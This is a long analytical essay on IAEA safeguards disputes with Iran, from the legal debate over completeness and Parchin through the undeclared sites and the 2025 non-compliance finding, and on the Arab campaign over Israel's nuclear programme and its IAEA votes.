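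Joyner also found that the agency had relied on a poor source. In its reports on Iran, the agency cited a March 1995 meeting to show that the Board had confirmed the duty to check completeness. According to the meeting record, the chairman read out his own summary, the delegates of the Philippines, Brazil and China raised objections or reservations, and the meeting ended without a vote. Rockwood replied that the Board often makes decisions through a chairman's summary, and had found Iraq and Romania in non-compliance that way. She also had better examples, such as the 1993 resolution in which the Board called it "essential to verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of North Korea's first report. In the exchange that Ford reprinted, Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist, added that the agency's full membership, which includes Iran, had endorsed the same duty in its latest safeguards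 resolution, and that he could find no sign that any state had objected.

Joyner is right that the Board cannot decide alone what a treaty with Iran means. Neither side took the question to arbitrators, and arbitrators may not review a Board finding under Article 19. Iran might have persuaded them that it could lawfully refuse a visit, but the Board could still have reported Iran because the agency was unable to verify.

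It is less clear whether Iran could lawfully refuse a special inspection. Joyner compared special inspections with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any member can request anywhere in another member's territory. The host must allow the inspection unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The safeguards agreement has no such rule, and Joyner reads the Board's power to "call upon" a state in urgent cases as a power to make requests that the state may turn down. But the same clause refers to "the required action", which suggests an obligation, and in April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance after it had rejected a special inspection.

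The Board did not test the question with Iran. In 1993 it had called access in North Korea "essential and urgent" for verifying compliance with the safeguards agreement. In September 2012 it used the same words about Iran's cooperation, but for the stated purpose of restoring "international confidence", which is not the purpose given in the urgent-action clause. The agency never requested a special inspection of Parchin.

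Joyner goes too far in claiming that Parchin had nothing to do with nuclear material. The agreement does not cover explosives research as such, but a hydrodynamic test can use natural uranium, which Iran would have had to declare. Inspectors could hardly rule that out without taking samples. Ford (2012) recalled that Iran had once denied the agency's jurisdiction over Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors later took samples there and found enriched uranium. The agreement gives no guidance on how strongly the agency must suspect that nuclear material is present before it may ask to look.

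Security Council decisions gave Iran's duty to open Parchin a firmer basis. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, required Iran to give the agency access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for. Joyner had argued about an earlier resolution that the Council can bind Iran but cannot enlarge the powers of a separate organisation. Barry Kellman, another law professor, replied under Joyner's post that UN members must carry out such decisions and that Iran had accepted this when it joined. Both could be right, in which case Iran was defying the Council without necessarily breaching its safeguards agreement. Iran said it did not accept the resolutions, but a UN member cannot opt out of them. The system is unequal, however, because the five permanent members can veto any such order against themselves or a friend.

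Some of Joyner's opponents worried mainly about how governments might use his arguments. In *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* (2012), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, and Albright feared that arguments like his "could provide a fig leaf" to governments reluctant to hold Iran to account. Few governments on the Board seem to have wanted such an excuse. In November 2011 the Board voted 32 to 2 to press Iran on the weapons questions, with Cuba and Ecuador against and Indonesia abstaining. The vote in September 2012 was 31 to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador, Egypt and Tunisia abstaining. All the governments that voted against or abstained belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, but most of the Movement's members on the Board voted yes.

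### The State-level concept

Completeness also came up in a wider argument between 2012 and 2014 over how the IAEA decides where to send its inspectors. For years inspectors had worked from a checklist, so a given type of plant got much the same treatment in every country. Under the "State-level concept", IAEA staff look at a country as a whole, work out the routes by which it could get material for a bomb, and plan inspections around those routes. For example, according to Rockwood, if they are satisfied that a country is not secretly extracting plutonium from used fuel, they can visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

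The staff also weigh six "State-specific factors": the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's past conclusions, the country's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its accounting system, the measures the agency can use there, the country's cooperation, and the agency's experience in the country. Two countries with identical reactors can therefore get different numbers of inspections.

The agency had been working this way for about a decade when several governments began to attack the practice in June 2012. Iran was among the critics, but Russia was the most outspoken, accusing the staff of making decisions "behind closed doors". Rockwood found Russia's role surprising, because a nuclear-weapon state has no comprehensive agreement of its own. For *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, Mayhew (2021) interviewed former officials and diplomats about the dispute.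 He traced it partly to the Board's 2011 finding, based largely on American intelligence, that Syria was non-compliant, and partly to the agency's failure to explain itself, including a senior official's 2010 speech that made an established practice sound new.

Some governments thought that judging states by their accounting systems would disadvantage developing countries, which are the least likely to have advanced ones. Others said that nobody could measure "cooperation" objectively, so politics would influence the assessments. Some also suspected that the agency wanted to use Additional Protocol powers indirectly in countries that had never accepted the Protocol.

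Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, first responded in August 2013 with an 11-page report, which was very badly received. His staff then spent a year collecting governments' questions and answering them in technical meetings, and in 2014 he issued a much longer document that even some of the critics received well. The agency argued that a good accounting system reduces the number of inspections, and that a country with a weak one is offered help rather than judged to have failed. To assess cooperation, the staff said they would look at whether reports are complete and on time, whether inspectors get access, how the state responds to questions, and whether it accepts inspectors, gives them visas and respects their legal immunities. In a 2014 resolution, the agency's full membership added its own assurance that the concept "does not, and will not, entail the introduction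 of any additional rights or obligations".

This is a good answer for developing countries but a weaker one on cooperation. Mayhew argues, correctly, that the agency can easily put numbers on its measures, but a government that turns inspectors away because it thinks their request is unlawful will still score badly. Iran was in that position over Parchin, and counting its refusals would not show whether it was entitled to refuse. Russia's delegate was not satisfied either, and complained in October 2014 that states had to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information".

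Still, the agency does not apply the method only to Iran. By the end of 2019 it had drawn up State-level plans for 131 countries. Rockwood mainly feared that governments would use the dispute to deny that the agency has any duty to check whether a country's declarations are complete. A country with only the older agreement, "such as Iran", could then stop the agency from following up signs of undeclared material.

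### Managed access and the samples of 2015

Iran agreed to a limited inspection as part of a larger bargain, without conceding its legal position. On 14 July 2015, the day it concluded the nuclear deal with six world powers, it signed a "road-map" with the IAEA for settling the old weapons questions by the end of the year. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin.

The arrangement was an unusual form of managed access. Normally the host and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors need to learn, then look for the least revealing way for them to learn it. Under the model Additional Protocol, limits on access must not prevent the agency from getting credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. Iran was not applying the Protocol in 2015, so the two sides had to negotiate their own terms. They had also done this in 2014, when Iran gave managed access to its Gchine uranium mine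 and the agency found the activity there consistent with what Iran had told it.

At Parchin, Iranian staff took the samples themselves by wiping surfaces in places that interested the IAEA. Inspectors directed the work but were not physically present, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. They monitored it with video, still cameras and GPS tracking, Erdbrink and Sanger (2015) reported in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*. The agency then tracked the samples on their way to analysis. On 20 September, after the sampling, Amano and his deputy for safeguards walked through the building.

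Critics asked how the agency could vouch for samples that Iran had collected, and the question came up again in a news report, *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*. Amano answered that the samples were "authentic" and that the agency could confirm the integrity of the process, in a statement carried by Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015). Cameras and tracking are a reasonable safeguard against swapped samples or samples from the wrong room, but a poor substitute for an inspector who notices fresh paint and asks to sample underneath it. Inspectors usually examine a room before deciding where to sample, but at Parchin they visited only after the samples had been taken.

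Amano and his deputy saw no chamber, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. The samples contained no explosives or ingredients for them, so they did not support Iran's account that the building had been a chemical store. This is not conclusive, because a refurbishment that removed traces of tests could also have removed traces of chemicals. The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA judged that two were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

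In October Iran produced an aerial photograph to challenge the agency's satellite evidence. The agency then acquired more images from the summer of 2000, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder. The agency concluded that its information did not support Iran's account of the building, and that the clearance work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify. It did not claim to have proved that Iran had tested anything there.

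Self-sampling probably harmed the evidence less than the three years of delay before it. The method would have mattered most if the results had cleared Iran, because critics could then have said that Iranian staff had sampled the wrong places. Inspectors should still have examined the building again in person because of the two uranium particles, but the assessment records no second round of sampling there.

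On the programme as a whole, the agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some activity continued after 2003, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It found no sign of a hidden fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had declared late.

On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted by consensus a resolution that closed the matter and noted that Iran had completed the road-map on schedule. The six powers had promised to propose this resolution, and the nuclear deal depended on it. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, called the deal the agency's "greatest noncompliance reporting challenge yet". Iran had done extensive work at the site the inspectors wanted to see, then given an explanation they did not believe, and the Board imposed no penalty. That is hard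 to reconcile with the complaint that the agency always holds Iran to a harsher standard than others.

The settlement left the facts about the building unresolved. According to FDD (2019), Iranian records that Israel seized in 2018 point to more explosive tests at Parchin than the IAEA had reported. FDD is a Washington think tank that has long campaigned for pressure on Iran.

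## Undeclared sites and Israeli intelligence, 2018–2025

Israeli agents took those records from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed some of them on television in April. Most of the records concern a suspected weapons programme that formally ended in 2003. Iran calls them forgeries. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) that the IAEA now holds the whole collection. They are critics of Iran and wanted the Board to send Iran's case to the Security Council.

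On 27 September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material at Turquzabad, a district on the edge of Tehran, and urged the IAEA to inspect it. Iran had never declared the site. According to its comprehensive report of May 2025, the agency began watching the site through commercial satellite images but at first could not confirm the public claims, so it did not raise them with Iran. From early November the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019 the agency asked Iran whether it had kept nuclear material there, and Iran said no. In February the agency asked about shipping containers that had moved in and out since 2010.

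Inspectors visited on 22 February 2019 and took environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic traces of nuclear material. The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found particles of low-enriched uranium, some enriched to 18 per cent, and traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and hardly exists in nature.

Iran replied that Turquzabad was a scrapyard and might have received old equipment from declared plants. It mentioned one item from the Isfahan conversion plant that a uranium mill at Bandar Abbas had sold. Inspectors checked those places and found that the Turquzabad particles lacked impurities common at Bandar Abbas. To explain the scraped ground, Iran said the landlord had asked the tenant for minor alterations before the property changed hands.

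### Two more sites

The agency also wanted to visit Varamin, near Tehran, and a place near Abadeh, in central Iran, that it calls Marivan. It found both sites by comparing photographs taken from the ground with satellite images. The shape of the mountains helped it identify Marivan.

In July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran about the Turquzabad samples, demolition began at Marivan. The agency asked Iran to stop, but the work went on until December. Iran later blamed scrap collectors who wanted the iron. The agency sent Iran questions about the site, along with photographs, but Iran did not answer. In January 2020, it refused the agency's requests to visit Marivan and Varamin.

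According to the International Crisis Group, Iran's envoy in Vienna called the allegations fabricated and said Iran was applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily, not as a legal obligation. This was a weak defence. Iran was free to stop applying the Protocol, as it later did, but in January 2020 it still claimed to be applying the Protocol while refusing visits under it.

Grossi went to Tehran in August 2020 and settled the matter in a joint statement with Iran. Iran agreed to open both sites "voluntarily", and the agency said it would not ask to visit any other undeclared place, based on the information it then had. Iran and the agency also said the questions concerned only nuclear material and activities subject to safeguards. Inspectors visited Marivan on 27 August and Varamin on 28 September.

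Inspectors found processed natural uranium at Varamin. In Marivan's support area, they found depleted uranium, which has less of the fissile isotope than natural uranium. They could not enter a control bunker at Marivan's explosives range, and the bunker was gone by January 2021.

### Iran's case against the evidence

Iran made its fullest reply in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an 18-page note that the IAEA circulated on 3 June. Iran argued that assessments must rest "solely upon verified, credible, and non-controversial sources", and that the agency had instead relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which had sabotaged Iranian plants and assassinated Iranian scientists. It also pointed out that Israel had nuclear weapons and was not a party to the NPT.

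This is a serious complaint. Dawn reported that Israel had pointed out all three sampled sites in 2018. A hostile government can cause an inspection in a rival's territory by handing over a file. It can choose the place and time, and it risks little if the tip is false. A state that has killed scientists would hardly hesitate to alter a photograph or plant uranium dust. The accused government must then explain events from twenty years earlier, sometimes without seeing the documents against it. Iran can also send the agency information about Israel, but the agency has no right to inspect Dimona.

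The agency answers that intelligence may prompt a question, but inspectors then do their own work. In the May 2025 report, it explained that it compares information from other governments with the state's declarations, open sources, and inspection results. When Grossi presented the case to the Board on 9 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025), he began with the uranium particles inspectors had found at the three sites.

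Iran's proposed rule would also make inspectors ignore information from a country's enemies, because any such information is controversial. Enemies are the people most likely to look for a country's secret sites, so a government could keep a hidden plant from being inspected as long as only an enemy had found it. Iran's exiled opponents were the first to publicly reveal the plant at Natanz.

### How much rests on the agency's own work

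The agency has a good answer to the charge that its findings at Turquzabad rest on Israeli intelligence. Netanyahu's speech drew its attention to the site, but inspectors found the uranium themselves and later matched some of it to a laboratory that Iran had already admitted using.

Between 1995 and 2000, the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran made uranium metal that Iran did not declare until 2003. Nearly all the metal came from a compound that Iran had imported from one foreign source and that had distinctive proportions of uranium-236 and uranium-234. The agency found particles with the same proportions at Turquzabad. To plant them, a saboteur would have needed uranium from the same source or very similar uranium. But the agency conceded that it had only recently told Iran about the match and that Iran might need more time to respond. Iran said it had received no information about the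 match.

The laboratory raised another problem, which did not come from Israeli intelligence. In March 2022 Iran used a tank at Isfahan to dissolve 302.7 kilograms of uranium metal and solid waste from the old experiments, which let the agency measure the uranium accurately for the first time. The level of uranium-236 was lower than it should have been, so other uranium must have diluted it. If the level had fallen by a tenth, for example, about a tenth of the uranium in the tank would have come from somewhere else. Iran agreed that the tank had held an unknown amount of leftover material. After subtracting that material, the agency found that the laboratory's waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The difference was much larger than measurement error could explain.

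Iran objected that nothing could be missing because the waste had been under IAEA seal the whole time. The seals show that nobody removed uranium after 2003, but not whether the original declaration was right. Iran sent corrected accounts in February 2024, and the agency accepted them for the Isfahan plant, but Iran withdrew them that October.

The agency's own evidence on Varamin is solid on the main point but thinner on the details. The agency concluded that the site was an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran said it had produced sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, but neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this. The agency also said that when the plant closed, workers sorted equipment into 13 containers, five of them "essential", and put small cylinders of uranium gas into one. It cannot have learned these details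 from swabs. Iran complained that inspectors had never asked it about the cylinders.

The samples from Marivan prove much less. Iran suggested that the depleted uranium came from mining work by another country in the 1960s and 1970s, and in May 2023 the agency said the matter was "no longer outstanding". It still believes that Iran carried out four explosive tests of full-scale hemispherical implosion systems there in 2003. That belief must rest largely on photographs and other documents, since depleted uranium in a support area cannot show what happened on the range. Iran disputes the photographs. Inspectors confirmed on site that the mountains and buildings are real, but a genuine photograph can carry a false date or description.

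The agency's answer is weakest for a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, which Iran had razed by 2004. The agency thought another visit would be pointless. It concluded from the documents and other information that scientists there had machined natural uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources, small devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. It also gave dates for two explosive tests, 15 February and 3 July. The agency had some independent support, because an analysis of the metal in the documents resembled one that Iran had supplied in 2003 for metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. A forger would have needed to know the composition of that metal. The resemblance is decent evidence of where the metal came from, but it doesn't establish what anybody did with it. Inspectors searched the laboratory in 2020 and 2021 for a uranium disc they had seen in a photograph. They did not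 find it, and could not rule out that Iran had melted it down.

The claim that the agency's findings rest on its own samples is true of Turquzabad and mostly true of Varamin. For the other two sites, the agency asked governments to trust its judgement of documents that Iran calls forged. It should have published more about how it tested those documents.

### The sabotage theory

At a meeting in March 2022, Iran suggested instead that someone had planted the particles, saying it had exhausted every other possibility. In a September 2023 letter quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that the lack of any other explanation "would reasonably imply" sabotage. That follows only if Iran had never stored uranium there, which was the question in dispute.

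Security camera footage also offered a way to check what had happened at Turquzabad. Inspectors there in 2019 had noticed an unusual number of cameras on one warehouse and asked what they had recorded. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech. The agency replied that photographs, including some in the Iranian media, showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that such photographs existed and said the agency should have produced them.

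At a meeting in Tehran on 28 May 2025, Iran presented what it described as an intelligence investigation. Iran alleged that a secret network of Iranians, some with second passports, had worked with citizens of at least three other countries to contaminate Varamin and Turquzabad. It handed over official documents in Persian, Western press material and printouts of two emails. Iran Daily's *Israel behind ‘sabotage, contamination’ in disputed sites* reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed Israel by name. The IAEA found no evidence of sabotage at Turquzabad in the material and did not change its assessment. Iran promised more documents.

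Sabotage is possible. Israel has certainly had people inside Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency cannot say where the particles enriched to 18 per cent came from. But planted particles would not explain the missing uranium at the laboratory, or why people kept clearing sites around the time inspectors took an interest in them.

### What the agency concluded in May 2025

Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. Iran kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and moved at least some of it to a place the agency could not identify. Because Iran's explanations were not technically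 credible, the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks, or hidden.

It also reported no credible sign that such a programme was continuing. But it was worried that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to 60 per cent, though it acknowledged that enrichment under safeguards is not in itself forbidden. It said it could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful.

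Iran protested that the Board had closed these questions in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found this unconvincing because the agency was now accounting for nuclear material, a task that no Board decision about past weapons work could end. Iran had accepted this distinction between nuclear accounting and past weapons work in the 2020 joint statement. Still, an account of implosion tests and neutron sources goes well beyond accounting for material, and Iran had some reason to feel that the earlier investigation had been reopened.

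Iran had less reason to complain that the agency discussed four sites when only two were still outstanding, because the Board had asked for an assessment of "past and present" issues.

### Six votes

The Board voted on the undeclared sites six times. It called for access in June 2020 and for answers in its two 2022 resolutions. In June 2024 it threatened to order a comprehensive report, and it ordered one that November.

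| Date | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 17 November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Russia and China voted against every resolution, and Burkina Faso joined them on the last two. All seven abstainers in 2020 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement. The Morung Express' *U.N. nuclear watchdog's board raises pressure on Iran over suspect sites* lists them as Azerbaijan, India, Mongolia, Niger, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand. The June 2022 resolution, whose text appears in Iran Times' *Text of IAEA resolution on Iran* (2022), passed by the widest margin, with only India, Libya and Pakistan abstaining.

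By June 2024 the majority had shrunk to 20 votes in favor, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. The Board's membership changes every year, which may explain part of the fall. Iran was right to say that many governments had not supported the November 2024 resolution, but few of them had opposed it.

Iran answered some of these votes by limiting monitoring or enriching faster. After the June 2022 vote, the agency removed, at Iran's request, all the cameras and monitors it had installed for the 2015 nuclear deal. In November 2024, inspectors confirmed that Iran was preparing to stop adding to its stock of 60 per cent uranium. Iran reversed those preparations after the draft resolution appeared, and blamed the Board for the loss of the agreement. Its complaint about the timing was fair, but a cap on new enrichment would not have answered any of the questions about the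 old sites.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (Jones, 2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote because they had no voting rights. The abstainers were Armenia, Brazil and nine non-aligned members: Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand. Three other non-aligned members, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco, voted yes.

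In its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and sites. It separately found, under Article 19, that the agency was unable to verify that nuclear material had not been diverted. Neither finding required the Board to decide that every page of the Israeli archive was genuine. Even if Iran doubted the documents, it still owed the agency an explanation for the uranium in the agency's samples. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, and the resolution's American and European sponsors called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran.

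Israel attacked Iran the next day.

### Accusations of spying and leaks

Iran accused the agency of effectively paving the way for the attack with its May report, according to Iran Daily's *Araghchi* (2025). Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the Board voted, and the agency had reported no credible sign of a current weapons programme. But the finding gave Israel a useful argument just before the war.

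In a March 2025 note, which the IAEA circulated, Iran also accused the agency of breaches of confidentiality and said that those responsible were legally liable. In June, Iranian state media reported that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed, citing documents that Iranian intelligence said it had obtained from Israel.

If true, this would be a grave betrayal. But Iran was asking people to believe papers that its own spies had taken from an enemy, the kind of evidence it had told the agency to reject. In this case, inspectors could not take samples to test the papers' claims. In its long formal note of 3 June, Iran accused the agency of using Israeli information but not of supplying any to Israel.

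In the 2020 joint statement, the agency had promised to protect safeguards information under its established rules. In May 2025 it accused Iran of collecting and analysing highly confidential IAEA documents, and said it had conclusive evidence. Albright and colleagues say the documents included questions that inspectors were planning to ask. The agency's report did not explain how Iran had got the documents. Iran called the accusation slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

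By then, Iran had repeatedly barred experienced inspectors, including some from the three European states behind the Board's resolutions, and said it could not be expected to trust people from those countries. The agency acknowledged Iran's right to reject individual inspectors but objected that Iran was using it to punish governments for their positions on the Board. Iran replied that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's Iran office, and that 493 of the 682 inspections the agency carried out in 2024 in states without an Additional Protocol took place in Iran. Those inspections were at sites Iran had declared.

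## The campaign over Israel's own nuclear programme

IAEA inspectors have visited Iran for decades but have no right to enter Israel's reactor at Dimona. Iranian officials usually cite this contrast to argue that nobody should press Iran. Arab governments, often with Iran's support, conclude instead that Israel should join the NPT and open all its nuclear facilities. They have argued for this at the UN, at NPT conferences and at the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members. Many more governments agree with them than have ever supported Iran's refusals.

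### Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had placed its nuclear programme under safeguards. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities" under IAEA safeguards.

The Council asked Israel to accept inspection without asking it to join the NPT, so Israel's absence from the treaty cannot be a reason for never raising the subject. But the Council set no deadline or penalty and did not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter it uses to order states to act. From 2006 it invoked Chapter VII against Iran several times and imposed sanctions. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009), Egypt's delegate complained 28 years after Resolution 487 that nobody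 had taken a single step to implement it.

This comparison supports Iran's argument up to a point. The Council asked both countries to accept inspectors but enforced only its request to Iran, and the United States would almost certainly have vetoed any attempt to enforce the request to Israel. But the Council had a ground for acting against Iran that it lacked against Israel, because the Board had found Iran in breach of an agreement it had signed.

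### The 1995 resolution and the conference that never met

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. When the parties met in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension, but Egypt and other Arab states were reluctant to make their own promises permanent while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

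The conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, and adopted a resolution on the Middle East. The sponsors were the United States, Britain and Russia, the NPT's depositaries, which keep its official papers. In the resolution, the parties called on every state in the region to join the NPT, accept full safeguards and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also called on all parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to make their "utmost efforts" to bring the zone about. The text did not name Israel, but the parties named it at their five-yearly Review Conference in 2000.

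The IAEA's own work on the idea has gone slowly. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), a paper for a UN meeting on the zone, traces the work to 1988, when the General Conference first asked for a study of how safeguards might apply across the region. In 1991 the Conference asked the Director General to prepare a model agreement. In 2025 Grossi was still consulting governments to find the common ground he needed to develop one. In 2000 the Conference requested a forum on the experience of other regions, which did not meet until November 2011.

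In 2010 the parties to the NPT agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. The UN Secretary-General and the three depositaries were to convene it, and Jaakko Laajava, a Finnish diplomat, was to arrange it. The conference never met. Laajava held five rounds of consultations in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014. Israel sent senior officials to all five, and the United States said Israel would have attended the conference once everyone had agreed on an agenda. Israel's delegate said that Iran and Syria had boycotted the talks and that certain Arab states had then ended them, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2016), the minutes of a General Conference session in September 2015. The Non-Aligned Movement blamed the conveners.

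The dispute then caused the 2015 Review Conference to fail. Egypt and its allies wanted the Secretary-General to convene the zone conference by a fixed date, whether or not every state in the region had agreed on the agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. Review Conferences work by consensus, so this one ended with no final document on any subject. Four months later in Vienna, the American delegate, Thomas Countryman, denied that his country was responsible and offered to tell anyone interested which delegation was, and Egypt's delegate replied that a video of the whole session was on the UN website.

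Iran's delegate said the three governments had blocked the document only to protect a non-party. The governments did have a practical objection, since a conference about Israel's weapons would achieve little if Israel stayed away. But requiring agreement on the agenda first also gave Israel a veto over a commitment that the treaty's members had made to one another, which the Arab states had good reason to resent.

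The UN General Assembly has since set up a yearly conference on the zone. It first met in November 2019, and its seventh session was due in November 2026. Israel has not attended the conference. The 2026 Review Conference also ended without a final document, so it produced no new endorsement of the zone.

### The votes on "Israeli nuclear capabilities"

Arab states have tried to get the IAEA's General Conference to adopt a resolution calling on Israel to join the NPT and put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Every member of the agency has one vote, and resolutions of this kind are not binding.

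| Date | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 September 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 24 September 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 20 September 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
| 25 September 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 17 September 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

The sponsors barely won in 2009. Canada moved to adjourn the debate, which would have blocked the resolution for that year, and lost by 53 votes to 45. Sweden then asked for a pause so that European Union members could consult, and that motion failed in a 49 to 49 tie. The Conference adopted the resolution minutes later, with 16 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay voted to keep the debate going but then abstained on the resolution.

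This was the sponsors' first success in nearly 20 years of trying, according to Nurja and Crail's *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short*. They lost the next year, when 54 members abstained or were absent. They put no text forward in 2011 or 2012, while the zone conference was still expected, but tried again in 2013 after the conference had failed to meet. Davenport's *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution* counts 18 Arab sponsors that year. For 2014, Davenport's *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA* gives 17, while The Times of Israel's *IAEA rejects Arab-backed resolution pressuring Israel to join NPT* reports 18 backers and 27 abstentions.

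In 2015 Egypt submitted the resolution for 18 Arab League states, although Israel had tried to persuade Egypt not to, according to the Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* (2015). Israel had also lobbied other governments for weeks. In its *PMO statement on results of the IAEA vote* (2015), the Israeli Prime Minister's Office called the result "a great victory" and credited a national effort led by Netanyahu. Oman's delegate said the resolution failed because many governments had given in to "pressure and blackmail".

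In 2015 Iran's delegate read out the Non-Aligned Movement's statement supporting the Arab position. In the roll call that then followed, 39 of the movement's members voted for the resolution, 10 voted against and 26 abstained. None had voted against in 2009. Eleven countries that had voted yes in 2009 abstained in 2015, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand.

Most of the states that explained their votes did not object to the idea of inspecting Israel. Thailand said it abstained to help keep a positive atmosphere. Brazil agreed on what it called the overarching issues. New Zealand voted no mainly because it had received the final wording too late to study it, and said it might vote differently in 2016. Japan thought a text aimed at Israel alone was unnecessary because the Conference had just adopted one for the whole region.

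That other resolution is the better measure of opinion. Egypt proposes it every year, and it covers all states in the Middle East. In 2015 it passed by 126 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, including those of Israel, the United States and Canada. At Israel's request the Conference voted separately on the paragraph calling on all states in the region to join the NPT, and only Israel voted against it. Britain, France and Germany voted for that paragraph and then against the resolution naming Israel. Since Israel was the only state in the region outside the treaty, the demands in the two texts were almost the same.

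### How each side argued

Lebanon's delegate, presenting the Arab case in 2009, said that every Arab state had joined the NPT and that Israel was the only country in the region that had not. He complained that some governments worked hard to keep Israel's name out of any resolution while accusing other countries without solid proof. He answered the objection that one resolution on the Middle East was enough by saying that the Conference's rules did not prevent it from adopting two. Egypt's delegate attacked Israel's position that peace must come before disarmament, asking how peace could last in a region where one state had nuclear weapons.

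Israel's delegate replied in 2009 that the Arab text was aimed at a country that had broken no treaty, though several of the text's sponsors had. He accused those sponsors of putting up a "diplomatic smokescreen" to hide their own violations, and said Iran and Syria were using their membership of the NPT to disguise a pursuit of nuclear weapons. He also said that Israel wanted a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but only at the end of a process that began with confidence-building and mutual recognition.

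Israeli officials still cite violations of the NPT. In a 2022 speech reported by i24NEWS, Michal Maayan, an Israeli envoy to the UN, said that four of the five serious violations had occurred in the Middle East. She argued that the treaty could not solve the region's security problems and that it was untenable to discuss a regional nuclear arrangement with governments that denied Israel's right to exist.

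Given Iraq's secret programme, this is a serious argument against relying on the treaty for Israel's safety, but a much weaker one against inspecting Israel. If the danger is secret programmes in the region, other governments there have the same reason to want assurance about Dimona that Israel has to want it about Natanz.

Israel also says that the Arab states single it out, and the complaint has some merit. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT either, but the General Conference has no yearly item on their arsenals. Pakistan voted in 2009 and 2015 to call on Israel to join the NPT, which Pakistan itself has refused to sign. India abstained both times, saying the text contained elements "extraneous to the Agency". The sponsors can reply that the parties to the NPT adopted a resolution on the Middle East in 1995 and none on South Asia, which gives them a special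 claim but hardly explains Pakistan's support.

Israel's other procedural objection, that the subject lies outside the IAEA's mandate, is unconvincing. Applying safeguards is one of the agency's main jobs, and it is normal for members to ask another member to accept them.

### After 2015

The Arab states said in 2015 that they would keep submitting the resolution whatever the outcome, but they stopped the following year. "We are not interested in resolutions that have no implementation mechanism," their envoy Wael al-Assad said in September 2016, according to a chronology published by the Institute for Palestine Studies. Losing by growing margins must also have influenced the decision.

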